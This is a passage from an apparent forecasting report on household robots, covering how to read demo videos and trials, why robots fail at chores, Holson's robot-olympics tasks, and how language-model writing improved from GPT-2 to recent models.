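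Human-shaped robots add to the problem because people judge them as they would a person. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, argues that a dance move by a robot arm just looks cool, while the same move by a humanoid leads viewers to assume it can do other things too.

### Showings that are harder to stage

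Some public demonstrations are much stronger evidence. Figure released an uncut hour of video in which a humanoid turned packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. According to Rivière and Denain, the robot sometimes struggled but recovered without long failures. Figure's *Scaling Helix* gives an average of 4.05 seconds per package, or nearly 900 packages an hour. With so many attempts, a company gains little by choosing its best take. If the outcome for each package were independent of the others, a robot with a true accuracy of 80% would have practically no chance of reaching 95% in any hour the company filmed. Dyna's 24-hour napkin run is strong evidence for the same reason.

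Figure's summary lists 4.05 seconds per package and about 95% accuracy side by side. Further down, Figure reports 94.4% accuracy for a version that took 4.31 seconds per package, and claims only "above 92%" for the faster version. If the faster version's accuracy is close to 92%, it makes about 40% more errors than the slower one. The comparison with human speed is also unclear. Rivière and Denain judged the robot in the hour-long video to be about four times slower than an average worker. But Adcock has since put human speed at about three seconds per package, which would make 4.05 seconds only about a third slower.

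Adcock told Bloomberg that in a still longer livestream, in May 2026, the robots handled close to 60,000 packages in about 50 hours, or one every three seconds. Earlier in the run he had claimed "zero failures" after more than 30,000 packages, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. But he told Bloomberg that 90% success at flipping packages for the scanner was still a goal. If every package needed flipping and the robots succeeded 90% of the time, about 6,000 of the 60,000 would have passed the scanner with the barcode in the wrong place.

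The two claims can both be true if "failure" means the whole operation stopped. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that the system resets automatically when a robot gets stuck, and that another robot can replace one that needs maintenance. The livestream is therefore good evidence that Figure can keep a sorting station running for two days, but weaker evidence that the robots sort accurately. The 90% goal is hard to reconcile with the 95% Figure claimed earlier, unless the faster pace or a different measure explains the difference.

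Generalist AI's demonstration in March 2026 is strong for a different reason. At GTC, a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia, its robot used two arms to pack a phone into a close-fitting box, a task that can easily crumple the cardboard. According to Generalist AI's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo*, the robot platform was new, reached the company's Boston office shortly before the show, and was doing the task there two days later. The company then shipped it to San Francisco for three working days of final preparation and used no data from the exhibition hall. The demonstration ran whenever the exhibition was open, over four days according to Wessling (2026), *3 robotics trends from NVIDIA GTC 2026*.

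Failed attempts are hard to hide when people can walk up at any time, and it is hard to train a robot on the scene when the hall is new. Staff also disturbed the robot with a hockey stick to show that it could recover. Several roboticists told Understanding AI that this was the most impressive demonstration they saw at the event, mainly because it took so little preparation. In the past, a change in lighting could make a robot demonstration fail.

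However, Generalist gives no success rate. It says performance in the hall was "identical" to performance in its offices, which could mean success with nine boxes in ten or with six. The demonstration also tested only a new place and a new robot body, with the same kind of phone and box throughout. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, considers new backgrounds basically solved for his company but still finds other changes difficult, such as when a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip gets one with buckles. In the pasta question, the robot would face both kinds of change, because a new kitchen has a different background and different pots, taps and hob.

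### What a good trial reports

Researchers who compare policies have developed rules that close many of these loopholes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, treats a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues as the standard reference. One person writes down what counts as success before the first attempt, and someone else scores the results. The researchers recreate the same starting positions for every policy by laying a reference image over the camera view. They report counts, such as 17 out of 20, because "85%" alone doesn't show how few attempts were made.

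The scorer should not know which policy is running. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the researchers ran every policy on one starting arrangement, in random order and without telling the operator which was which, before moving on to the next arrangement. Hiding the policy's identity prevents the operator from favouring one policy, perhaps without noticing. The ordering spreads slow changes, such as fading daylight or a wearing gripper, about equally over all the policies.

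The Toyota Research Institute applied similar rules on an unusually large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its researchers ran nearly 2,700 attempts on real robots, and people who had not run the tests rechecked the scoring of about 27% of them. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the researchers made 50 real-robot attempts for each combination of task, policy and condition, a number the institute chose rather than derived.

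If a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. With 20 attempts, the range is wider. *SuperSuit* (2026), a paper on teleoperation equipment, reports 17 successes in 20 attempts for one policy and gives a range of 64% to 95%. A household would find a robot at the lower end of that range a nuisance and one at the upper end useful.

*SuperSuit* also reports only the best of three saved versions of each policy, and acknowledges that this biases the rates upwards. If three versions each had a true success rate of 75% and were tested 20 times, the highest of their three scores would average about 83%.

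The number of attempts can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. If a robot folds each of five unfamiliar shirts ten times, the researchers have 50 attempts but only five shirts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that a claim about unfamiliar objects should rest on the number of objects. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulated test for industrial robots, also notes that each job in a long run starts from whatever state the previous job left behind, so treating the jobs as independent understates the uncertainty. In a home, a sock the robot drops may still be in its way an hour later. Applying the rule of three to each napkin or package in a single long run would therefore be too generous.

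For household chores, the report should also count every time a person intervenes by steering the robot, talking it through a step or putting something back. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots ran eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but needed teleoperation in many unusual situations. Without a count, readers can't tell whether people intervened once a week or every ten minutes.

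Testing a robot over many attempts is expensive, which helps explain why companies publish videos instead. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a method that checks results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In the paper's tests, this reduced the number of attempts by up to 70% compared with fixing the number in advance. Scoring partial progress also separated policies faster than scoring only success or failure. Forecasters should be careful with partial scores, though, because a robot can score highly without finishing the task.

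Independent testing has begun, but so far it mostly ranks policies. RoboArena arranges double-blind comparisons between pairs of policies at seven institutions and has collected thousands of attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that RoboArena publishes neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. Even a perfect ranking would show only which policy is best, and that policy might still fail most of the time.

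The test proposed for the pasta question requires at least eight successes in ten unfamiliar kitchens, which is a small sample by these standards. With one attempt per kitchen, a robot with a true success rate of 90% would pass 93% of the time. The chance of passing falls to 68% for a robot with a success rate of 80%, and to 17% for one with a rate of 60%. If the developer of the 60% robot could repeat the whole test five times and publish the best result, its chance of passing would rise to 60%. The question should therefore count only a test that the developer announces in advance.

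### Dismissing a first success

A skill that looks clumsy at first can improve quickly, and forecasters who have learned to distrust videos can miss this by dismissing the first success as a stunt. Early on, Figure's package-sorting robot turned the barcode the right way about 70% of the time, which is too low to be useful in a warehouse. Figure says the rate had reached about 95%, on a wider range of packages, about three months after it first deployed the system. Dancing improved similarly, from stiff walking at the 2025 gala to backflips a year later.

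Experts can also misjudge what hardware a task requires. Benjie Holson chose some of his Robot Olympics tasks because he thought they would require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, although they were far from reliable across the whole set of tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers without touch could do. A sceptic would have been right that the key video didn't show the robot could handle new locks, since it had trained on the ones in the video, but might still have missed that the robot could do the task without touch.

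According to Wessling, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at GTC that once a technology has been shown to exist, refining it takes less than five years. Huang has a financial interest in this claim because Nvidia sells chips to robotics companies, and self-driving cars took much longer than five years. A more careful forecaster would ask how quickly errors fall on the particular task after the first success.

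Figure published some of the data needed to answer this for package sorting. Increasing the training examples from 10 hours to 60 reduced the share of packages with a misplaced barcode from 11.8% to 5.6%. If every further sixfold increase also cut errors by about half, 2,160 hours would bring the success rate to nearly 99%. This extrapolates from one company's results on one task, and the gains could slow. Still, 2,160 hours is about one year of full-time work for one person, which a well-funded company can easily afford.

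Cooking would probably improve more slowly than sorting for the same effort. At about four seconds per package, a robot can sort more than 50,000 packages in 60 hours, but it can cook only 120 half-hour dinners in that time. A first video of a robot cooking a pasta dinner should raise a forecast for 2029, but a forecaster shouldn't expect the success rate for cooking to climb as fast as the rate for sorting packages did.

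## What a failure shows

A failure is harder to interpret than a success. One genuine success proves that a robot can do the task in at least one setting, but a failure shows only that one robot failed with the policy, instructions and objects it had that day. A forecast for 2029, however, has to cover every robot built by then.

A few failures prove little even about that one robot. If its true success rate is 52%, it will fail three times in a row about one time in nine. Even ten straight failures don't rule out a success rate of about one in four. After a hundred straight failures, it is fair to conclude that the robot can't do the task in its current form, but the forecast still depends on why it fails, because some problems can be fixed in an afternoon and others require somebody to design a new hand.

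### Five causes of failure

Most failures have one or more of five causes, and each has its own test.

| Cause | Test | How long a fix tends to take |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has seriously tried | Look for reported attempts and for training examples of the task | Days to months once somebody tries |
| Too little training data | Add recordings and see whether the success rate rises | Days for one setting, much longer for many settings |
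| Poor instructions | Reword the request and change nothing else | Minutes to days |
| Too little reliability | Repeat the task many times from the same starting position | Months to years |
| A body that cannot do it | Have a skilled person steer the robot through the task | One hardware redesign or more, unless another robot already has the right part |

The times are rough. They come from a few cases, mostly ones that companies reported about their own robots.

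Companies announce their successes and seldom mention what they haven't worked on. If no video exists of a robot doing some chore, every attempt may have failed, or nobody may have tried. An outsider can look for indirect signs that a developer has worked on the chore, such as how many hours of training examples it has recorded.

If a robot can do familiar tasks but fails at new ones, its training data is a likely cause. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on robots new to the task. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and real tests, tests for this problem separately from clumsiness. Some of its tasks depend on precise movement, while eight others require the robot to use skills from its training data in a new context. A robot that does well on the precise tasks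 and badly on the other eight probably needs more varied data.

Adding data is the direct test, but the result depends on which data the developer adds. In one experiment, Physical Intelligence removed the most varied fifth of its robot recordings and retrained its model, which then did much worse on unfamiliar tasks than a model trained without a random fifth. In another, the company trained models on increasing shares of its T-shirt and shorts recordings, starting with the best 30%. Performance kept rising when each recording was labeled for speed and quality. Without the labels, adding the worse recordings could make the model worse. So if more data brings no improvement, the developer may have added the wrong kind.

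If a robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails from the same starting position, the problem is reliability. Its body can evidently do the task, and its policy has learned at least one way of doing it. More recordings may also help, so this cause overlaps with a shortage of data. The other main remedy is practice by reinforcement learning, which can work quickly on a narrow task. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence described a method that uses a few hours of practice data to speed up precise tasks. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% across many homes takes much more work, because a developer has to find the rare errors before it can train the robot to avoid them.

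A developer can test a robot's hardware by having a skilled person control it. If the person completes the task, the motors, gripper and cameras are good enough, and the problem lies in the policy. Tau Robotics' operators in San Francisco already control a humanoid this way to make a bed or fill a dishwasher.

Physical Intelligence ran a more careful comparison on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings. Ten of its most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots by remote control, folded shirts with these arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80%. These arms can therefore fold a shirt at least four times in five, and perhaps more often, since the operators would probably improve with practice. If the operators had failed, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the remote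 controls could have been at fault.

### Changing only the instructions

Of the possible causes of a failure, the instructions are the easiest to test. The π0.7 robot that struggled to load a sweet potato into an air fryer reportedly succeeded about 5% of the time at first, and 95% of the time after the team spent roughly half an hour rewording its explanation of the task. These figures come from Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, which attributes them to TechCrunch.

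According to this account, the team didn't change the gripper or the training data in that half hour. Someone who saw only the early attempts, 19 in 20 of which failed, might have concluded that the gripper was wrong for the basket or that the robot needed weeks of teleoperation.

Physical Intelligence's announcement supports the direction of this change but not its size, since it gives neither figure. In its paper, Physical Intelligence writes that simply asking for a long, unfamiliar task like this one "would not work", because the task takes up to five minutes and has several stages. The paper's usual range for new tasks is 60% to 80%, so 95% is probably one of the model's best results.

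It is also unclear whether the robot reached 95% with instructions written in advance or with a person talking it through each step. The pasta question forbids live coaching but would allow a written recipe. This distinction may matter less in future, because after the company fine-tuned the robot's planner on the coaching sessions, the robot did about as well alone as with a coach on five new tasks.

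Rewording helps only if the policy follows instructions well. Physical Intelligence's older models did very poorly with the same kind of coaching, so the same test on one of them would have suggested a different cause. A habit from training can also override a clear instruction. The company had recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never from a microwave to a fridge, and its older models struggled when asked to do the second task. π0.7 could do it, but it needed a computer-generated picture of the goal as well as the instruction.

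### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 chores that amounted to a test of his own views on why robots fail. He had been disappointed by that summer's World Humanoid Robot Games, which featured events like kickboxing, because what people want from robots is chores. Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, warned that videos of robots folding laundry made them look more versatile than they were. Laundry happened to suit training by teleoperation, which developers mostly used for activities lasting 10 to 30 seconds. He listed four limits of this approach:

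- **Force:** the person steering can't feel how hard the robot is pushing or twisting.
- **Fingers:** operators struggle to do more with a robot hand than open and close it.
- **Touch:** robot hands have nothing close to the dense sensors in human skin.
- **Precision:** judging from videos, Holson guessed that robots were accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres.

Folding a towel avoids all four limits. It takes little force, a hand that only opens and closes can do it, a camera can see whether the grasp is good, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. Holson chose tasks that require robots to overcome these limits. To win a medal, a team had to send an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

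The table shows the results by January 2026. Physical Intelligence did the tasks marked "done" unless the table names another company.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob: done by IHMC Robotics | Push open a self-closing door with a lever handle: unclaimed | Pull open a self-closing door and go through: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out: unclaimed |
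| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Unlock a door with a key: done in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: done by Sunday Robotics | Use a dog waste bag: done | Peel an orange by hand: done only with a tool |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: done | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

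Holson had expected this to take much longer. He told Scientific American that he had aimed for some bronze tasks to be done in the first month or two, silver and gold tasks in the next six months, and the hardest after a year to a year and a half. In the original post, he estimated 3 to 10 years for the dress shirt task. IHMC Robotics had won the first medal by mid-October for getting through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. Physical Intelligence announced its results on 22 December, about three and a half months after the list appeared.

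Scientific American reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of 15 tasks. The company's post describes ten, plus peeling an orange, which it does not count because the robot used a metal tool and the rules forbade tools. The task with keys was also easier than Holson had intended, because the robot picked its key up from a table instead of having someone drop keys into its hand. For some other tasks, the company used a robot that could not move around, but says this did not change the difficulty.

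Besides misjudging the need for touch, Holson had thought that tasks with keys and socks needed hands with many fingers, and that a robot would need a special body to get its gripper wet. The newsletter issue *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints what is evidently his own verdict, that he "was wrong on all those counts".

Holson's experience had already suggested that simple grippers could do a lot. In a footnote to the original post, he recalls working in 2008 on a robot with one many-jointed hand and one big two-finger gripper. He ended up using the gripper for most of the tasks he did by remote control.

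The forecaster would probably have made a better forecast by steering the robot by hand than by listing its missing senses. Physical Intelligence trained its policies on recordings of people steering the robot, so somebody must have been able to do each task through the robot before the policy learned it. Once an operator had spread peanut butter with a pincer and no sense of touch, the hardware was no longer a good reason to expect a long wait before the robot could do it on its own.

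### What remained after the first round

Physical Intelligence says this was not a focused research project, and nine hours of recordings were enough for most tasks. So most of the tasks on the list seem to have remained unsolved mainly because nobody with a good pretrained model had tried them. The comparison model without robot pretraining completed only 9% of a task on average.

However, most of the tasks were far from solved by the stricter standards in this report's laundry question. The policies succeeded 52% of the time on average, so no more than about half of them can have reached 90%. Attempts got 72% of the way through a task on average, which means failed attempts got about 42% of the way if a success counts as full progress. The company says it could have done more to raise these rates. Four months later, its general model π0.7 came close to the specialist policies on several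 of the tasks without separate fine-tuning. This saves the developer work, but it doesn't show that robots have become more reliable at these tasks.

Holson now considers reliability and safety the biggest obstacles. He told Scientific American that a robot that turns one sock inside out might fail with another sock, on another table or in different light. In his experience, each step towards working more generally takes about ten times as much data. Starting from nine hours of recording, two such steps would take 900 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. A company could easily afford that for one valuable chore, but a hundred chores would take more than 40 person-years. After seeing the results, Holson changed his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, which still puts the earliest date in the 2030s.

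The tasks nobody had completed by January remained undone for different reasons. The dress shirt was a hardware problem, because Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve. More training could not fix that, though the company said its next hardware revision should. Even then, the robot would have to fasten a button, which Holson considers very hard in itself. One cause of failure can hide another, and a forecaster should allow time to solve both.

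Peeling an orange without a tool was also impossible for Physical Intelligence's gripper, but apparently not for every robot. In April 2026 the Chinese company Star Motion Era claimed that its robot had done it in 1 minute 47 seconds. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* compares this with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a tool. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) repeats the claim. Holson does not appear to have confirmed it, and neither account gives a success rate. If the claim is true, the problem was Physical Intelligence's choice of gripper, and another company solved it with a different hand within four months.

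The most misleading blank in the table is for the silver-medal door, which the robot has to push. Physical Intelligence's robot went through a self-closing door that it had to pull towards itself, which Holson ranked as harder. A robot could probably manage the push door too, and most likely nobody bothered to film it once a robot had done the gold-medal version.

### The harder list

Holson published 15 more tasks in January 2026, saying the first list had evidently been too easy. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he also admitted that he had become less confident in his guesses about difficulty.

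Several of the new tasks require faster or more forceful movement than anything on the first list. The robot has to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, drive a nail flush with the wood, and wind and throw a yo-yo. In others, it needs nimble fingers to separate an egg yolk using the shell, open a granola bar, find page 67 in a paperback while holding it, and sort a hand of playing cards.

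The longest group involves many steps, the whole body, or both. The tasks are to fry an egg and slide it onto a plate with the yolk still runny, make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, change a duvet cover, carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take the rubbish out to the kerb, get into a car and buckle up, and clean up a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue. Changing the duvet cover took Holson more than four and a half minutes, so a robot is allowed 46. Holson added the ketchup task, the last in the group, after readers complained that robots in cleaning videos seemed to wave the sponge around without cleaning much.

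The new list has lasted much longer than the first. By September 2026, no one had announced a solution to the fried egg task, and no post on Physical Intelligence's website up to 13 October announces an attempt at the new tasks. Holson's page shows no winners either, but this is weak evidence because he never added Physical Intelligence's successes to his first page.

Robots have come close to a few of these tasks. Figure reports that its humanoid makes beds in unfamiliar homes, though perhaps not with the two sheets, comforter and pillows that Holson requires. In its π0.7 tests, Physical Intelligence had a robot replace the bag in a bin, but taking out the rubbish also involves a door, some steps or a ramp, a gate and a heavy outdoor bin.

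Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids struggled to hammer nails at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks some of the more mundane events offered better insight into how humanoids will eventually help people. The hammering result rules out the explanation that nobody has tried the task, but it doesn't show whether the robots lacked a firm enough grip, fast enough control or simply enough practice.

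Most of the other tasks have gone nine months without a winner, but teams may not have been trying them. Physical Intelligence had already received the publicity from the first round, and few customers want a robot that throws a yo-yo. Companies want robots that cook and change beds, though, and would have good reason to publish a success. The lack of a winner for frying an egg should therefore lower a forecast for cooking pasta somewhat more than the lack of a winner for throwing a yo-yo.

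### The dispute over touch and hands

The first round did not settle whether robots need better hands. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argues that robots will not become dexterous without a sense of touch. He points out that every robotics researcher since Heinrich Ernst in 1961 has found manipulation hard. When a glass starts to slip or a screw catches its thread, people usually feel it before they see anything. A policy that learns from video, or from people steering a robot that has no touch sensors, never receives that signal. If Brooks is right, more such recordings will not be enough, and many of the remaining failures will last until the hardware changes.

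The strongest evidence on the other side comes from cameras mounted on the robot's wrists. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensing, Holson told Scientific American after a visit. The camera sits close enough to the fingers to see their rubber tips and the object bend under pressure. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the images show the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the policy can learn from them how hard to press. Sunday Robotics, which won the medal for rolling socks, has also chosen to rely on cameras instead of force sensing.

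These results also did not require a new kind of hand. Every arm in Physical Intelligence's π0.7 tests has a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design that Brooks dates to the mid-1960s. For the tasks on which such grippers now succeed, robots evidently lacked good enough control until recently.

Cameras can show a force only when they have a clear view of it. A robot can't see the keys it is feeling for in a pocket or the jar it is reaching for behind other jars. Holson says nobody yet knows how robots should handle such cases. He describes touch sensors, an obvious answer, as expensive, delicate and far behind cameras.

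Speed may also matter. Holson's rules allowed a robot ten times as long as he took himself, which gives it time to press, look and correct itself. A robot catching an egg has no time for that. Turning a key within one hand is also an open case. After the first round, Holson listed as unclaimed a version in which the robot receives the key in one gripper and has to use it without help from the other. The robot must let the key slide between its fingers by the right amount, which is hard to judge by sight when the fingers cover the key.

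Some companies are adding touch anyway. Figure says that touch sensors and cameras in the palms enabled some of the fine hand movements of its Helix 02 system. The newsletter that reprinted Holson's verdict also describes Figure's demonstration, in which a humanoid performed 61 actions in four minutes while walking around a room. The robot had both kinds of sensor, so we can't tell from the demonstration how much touch contributed.

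A better experiment would train one policy with the robot's touch sensors on and another with them off, then test both on the same robot and the same tasks. If touch raised the 52% average to 80%, Brooks would be largely right about what reliable work requires, even though a robot can sometimes succeed without touch. If touch made little difference, developers could save the cost of the sensors. No company in this dispute appears to have published such a comparison. Until one does, forecasters should give Brooks's argument a lot of weight for tasks where the robot can't see what it is gripping, and less for tasks such as stirring a pot.

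### Overheating

A robot's body may also be able to do a task but not keep doing it. Unitree's G1 humanoid is estimated to work for 5 to 15 minutes and then rest for ten, so it is active between a third and three-fifths of the time. At a three-hour party, it could dance for a total of 60 to 108 minutes, with a break after every few songs.

The heat comes mostly from the electric current in the motors. Doubling a motor's turning force takes roughly twice the current and produces roughly four times the heat, because the heat rises with the square of the current. A motor also produces heat when nothing moves, such as when a robot holds a full pot at arm's length or stands with bent knees.

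Overheating is easy to identify. If a robot fails after ten minutes, works again once it has cooled down and then fails at the same point, the policy is probably not at fault. A better policy can still help by choosing postures that need less force, such as standing with straighter legs. Otherwise the developer has to fit larger motors, different gears or better cooling, which may add weight for the legs to carry. The improvement in humanoid sprint times between 2025 and 2026 shows that robot bodies can change quickly. But a ten-second race ends before much heat builds up, so it is weak evidence that a robot could soon dance all evening.

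The simplest solution to overheating is often to work around it. Figure kept its package line running for two days partly because it could replace one robot with another. A robot on wheels doesn't need its motors to stay upright, and Holson also prefers wheeled robots for safety, since a humanoid that loses power falls over. Overheating is therefore a serious obstacle to one humanoid dancing without a break, but it matters much less for the pasta question, which doesn't require the robot to have legs.

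### Diagnosing the pasta dinner

The robot's body is probably not the main obstacle to cooking. By 2024, robots trained on examples from people steering them had sautéed shrimp, and a humanoid has since completed a 22-step dish in a live showing. Cameras also get a fairly clear view of pots and pans. The body could still be a problem for some steps, since opening a tight jar of sauce takes more twisting force than anything in laundry. Instructions are also unlikely to hold robots back for long if a written recipe or a few hours of coaching is enough. That leaves too little varied data and too little reliability, and both problems are harder to solve in an unfamiliar kitchen.

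A developer could test whether the hardware is good enough without training a policy. Skilled operators could steer a robot through the pasta dinner in ten kitchens that neither they nor the robot had seen before. If they served the meal in nine, a forecaster could largely stop worrying about the hardware and ask how quickly the company can collect recordings. If they served it in only five, a policy that merely copied them and did equally well would have about a 5% chance of reaching the required eight out of ten in a new test. No developer appears to have published such a trial, although it would cost far less than building the robot cook.

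## Language-model writing and other benchmarks that were solved quickly

Language models are the best-known example of a technology whose failures turned out to be temporary. In 2019, a model that could stay on one subject for a page was newsworthy. By 2026, newspaper readers taking a blind quiz were about as likely to choose a model's prose as a passage by a famous author. Many people who expect robots to cook soon have this history in mind. Whether it should raise a forecast about robots depends on what happened to the specific failures and whether the famous cases are typical.

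### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, after training it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) includes samples that stay coherent for a page or more, but OpenAI picked them by hand. On familiar topics such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time. Other samples repeated themselves, changed the subject for no reason or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

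GPT-2 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, but not always, so the number of attempts behind a published sample mattered as much as it does for robot videos. The Economist published an interview with GPT-2 in December 2019. For every answer it printed, it left out four that were less coherent or less funny, according to *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in The Gradient.

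GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OpenAI asked about 80 people in the US to tell its news articles of around 500 words from human ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 88% for articles from a deliberately bad model. It also reports that GPT-3 still repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence over long enough passages, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

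Language models improved unevenly across kinds of error. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), annotators marked errors in news text written by several models and by people. Some kinds of error became more common in the medium or large models. The annotators also found errors in the human articles, and jargon gave readers more trouble there than in the models' text. A model could therefore write as well as a person without being free of errors.

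ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three months after the end of a survey that asked AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that judges ruled ChatGPT had met five of these milestones, including giving good answers to questions with no definite correct answer. The researchers' median estimates for the five had ranged from four to ten years. They had also expected AI to write a high-school history essay in 2025, but Alexander says it did so in 2023.

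### Two lists of things models could not do

Marcus published his list of GPT-2's failures in January 2020. He granted that the model was fluent and usually stayed on topic, but when he gave it the beginnings of simple stories, its continuations showed that it could not follow what was happening. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. In August 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, where they wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit".

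In 2022 Alexander tried 15 of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. The table shows his results, from Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*.

| Prompt | Original failure | Newer GPT-3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 failed, January 2020** | | |
| Two trophies on a table, plus another | Five trophies | Three: passed |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 cookies | Four: passed |
| Keys left in a pub | "On that old genie" | In my purse: failed |
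| Water left in a broken bottle | A few drops of beer | A third of a litre: failed |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid | You get sick of it | You probably die: passed |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | The foot cramps | The foot bleeds: unclear |
| Language of someone from Mykonos | Creole | Greek: passed |
| Language of someone from Trenton | Spanish | Spanish: unclear |
| Language of someone from Hamburg | English | German: passed |
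| **GPT-3 failed, August 2020** | | |
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip: passed |
| Table too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take off the table's legs: passed |
| Lawyer with stained trousers | Wears a bathing suit to court | Same, but notes that it is inappropriate: half credit |
| Present for Jack, who already has a top | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom": failed |
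| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's: passed |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Somebody founds a cremation association | The ash makes it bitter: passed |

Alexander scored this as 5 to 7 out of 9 on the first list and 4.5 out of 6 on the second. Some of the remaining failures depended on wording. When he asked the model directly where the keys were, he got the answer that they were on the table in the bar.

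Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a user gave it the same 15 prompts and reported that it answered all of them correctly. Language models therefore took up to about three years to solve the last items on the first list, somewhat longer than the "year or two" in Alexander's summary. He had also left out some of Marcus's prompts, including the ones about simple logic.

By 2023, the prompts had been online for years, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, but this probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Alexander tried a similar prompt alongside each original to check whether OpenAI had just added Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had. The GPT-4 user also changed a couple of the prompts and got equally good answers.

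Marcus and Davis anticipated another objection, that GPT-3 could often answer correctly if someone rephrased the question. It got the juice problem right when they presented it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That uncertainty is a good reason not to trust such a model with medical advice, but it was less useful for forecasting, because a model that succeeds with one wording in several already has some of the ability, and later versions needed less rephrasing.

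Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find many failures. He claimed only that the next version would fix most of the particular problems people had listed. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the lists as tests of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does.

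These positions are compatible. Models can solve every item on a list within three years while critics keep finding new failures, and neither fact establishes whether models understand language as people do. The pasta question resembles an item on a list because it names one task and one date, so Alexander's narrower claim is the relevant one for this forecast.

### What readers still complain about

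Whether models now write well depends on who is judging. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and finds that ordinary readers often preferred model-written text, while literary experts consistently preferred human-written text.

A larger experiment showed that the experts' preference could be reversed. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers, most from leading US writing programmes, compete with three models. The writers and models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author. The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the experts strongly preferred the human excerpts, but the general readers already thought the models' were better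 written.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, after which the experts preferred its excerpts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which apparently reports on the same experiment, found that the experts preferred the human text 82.7% of the time before fine-tuning and the AI text 62% of the time afterwards. A program for detecting AI writing caught 97% of the earlier excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author. Training on suitable examples removed the clichés that experts had disliked, so these were evidently not a fixed limit of the model.

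In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz with five short passages by well-known authors, each paired with one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*, a marketing blog, reports that 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred the AI's writing. The results for each pair in *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* suggest a closer contest:

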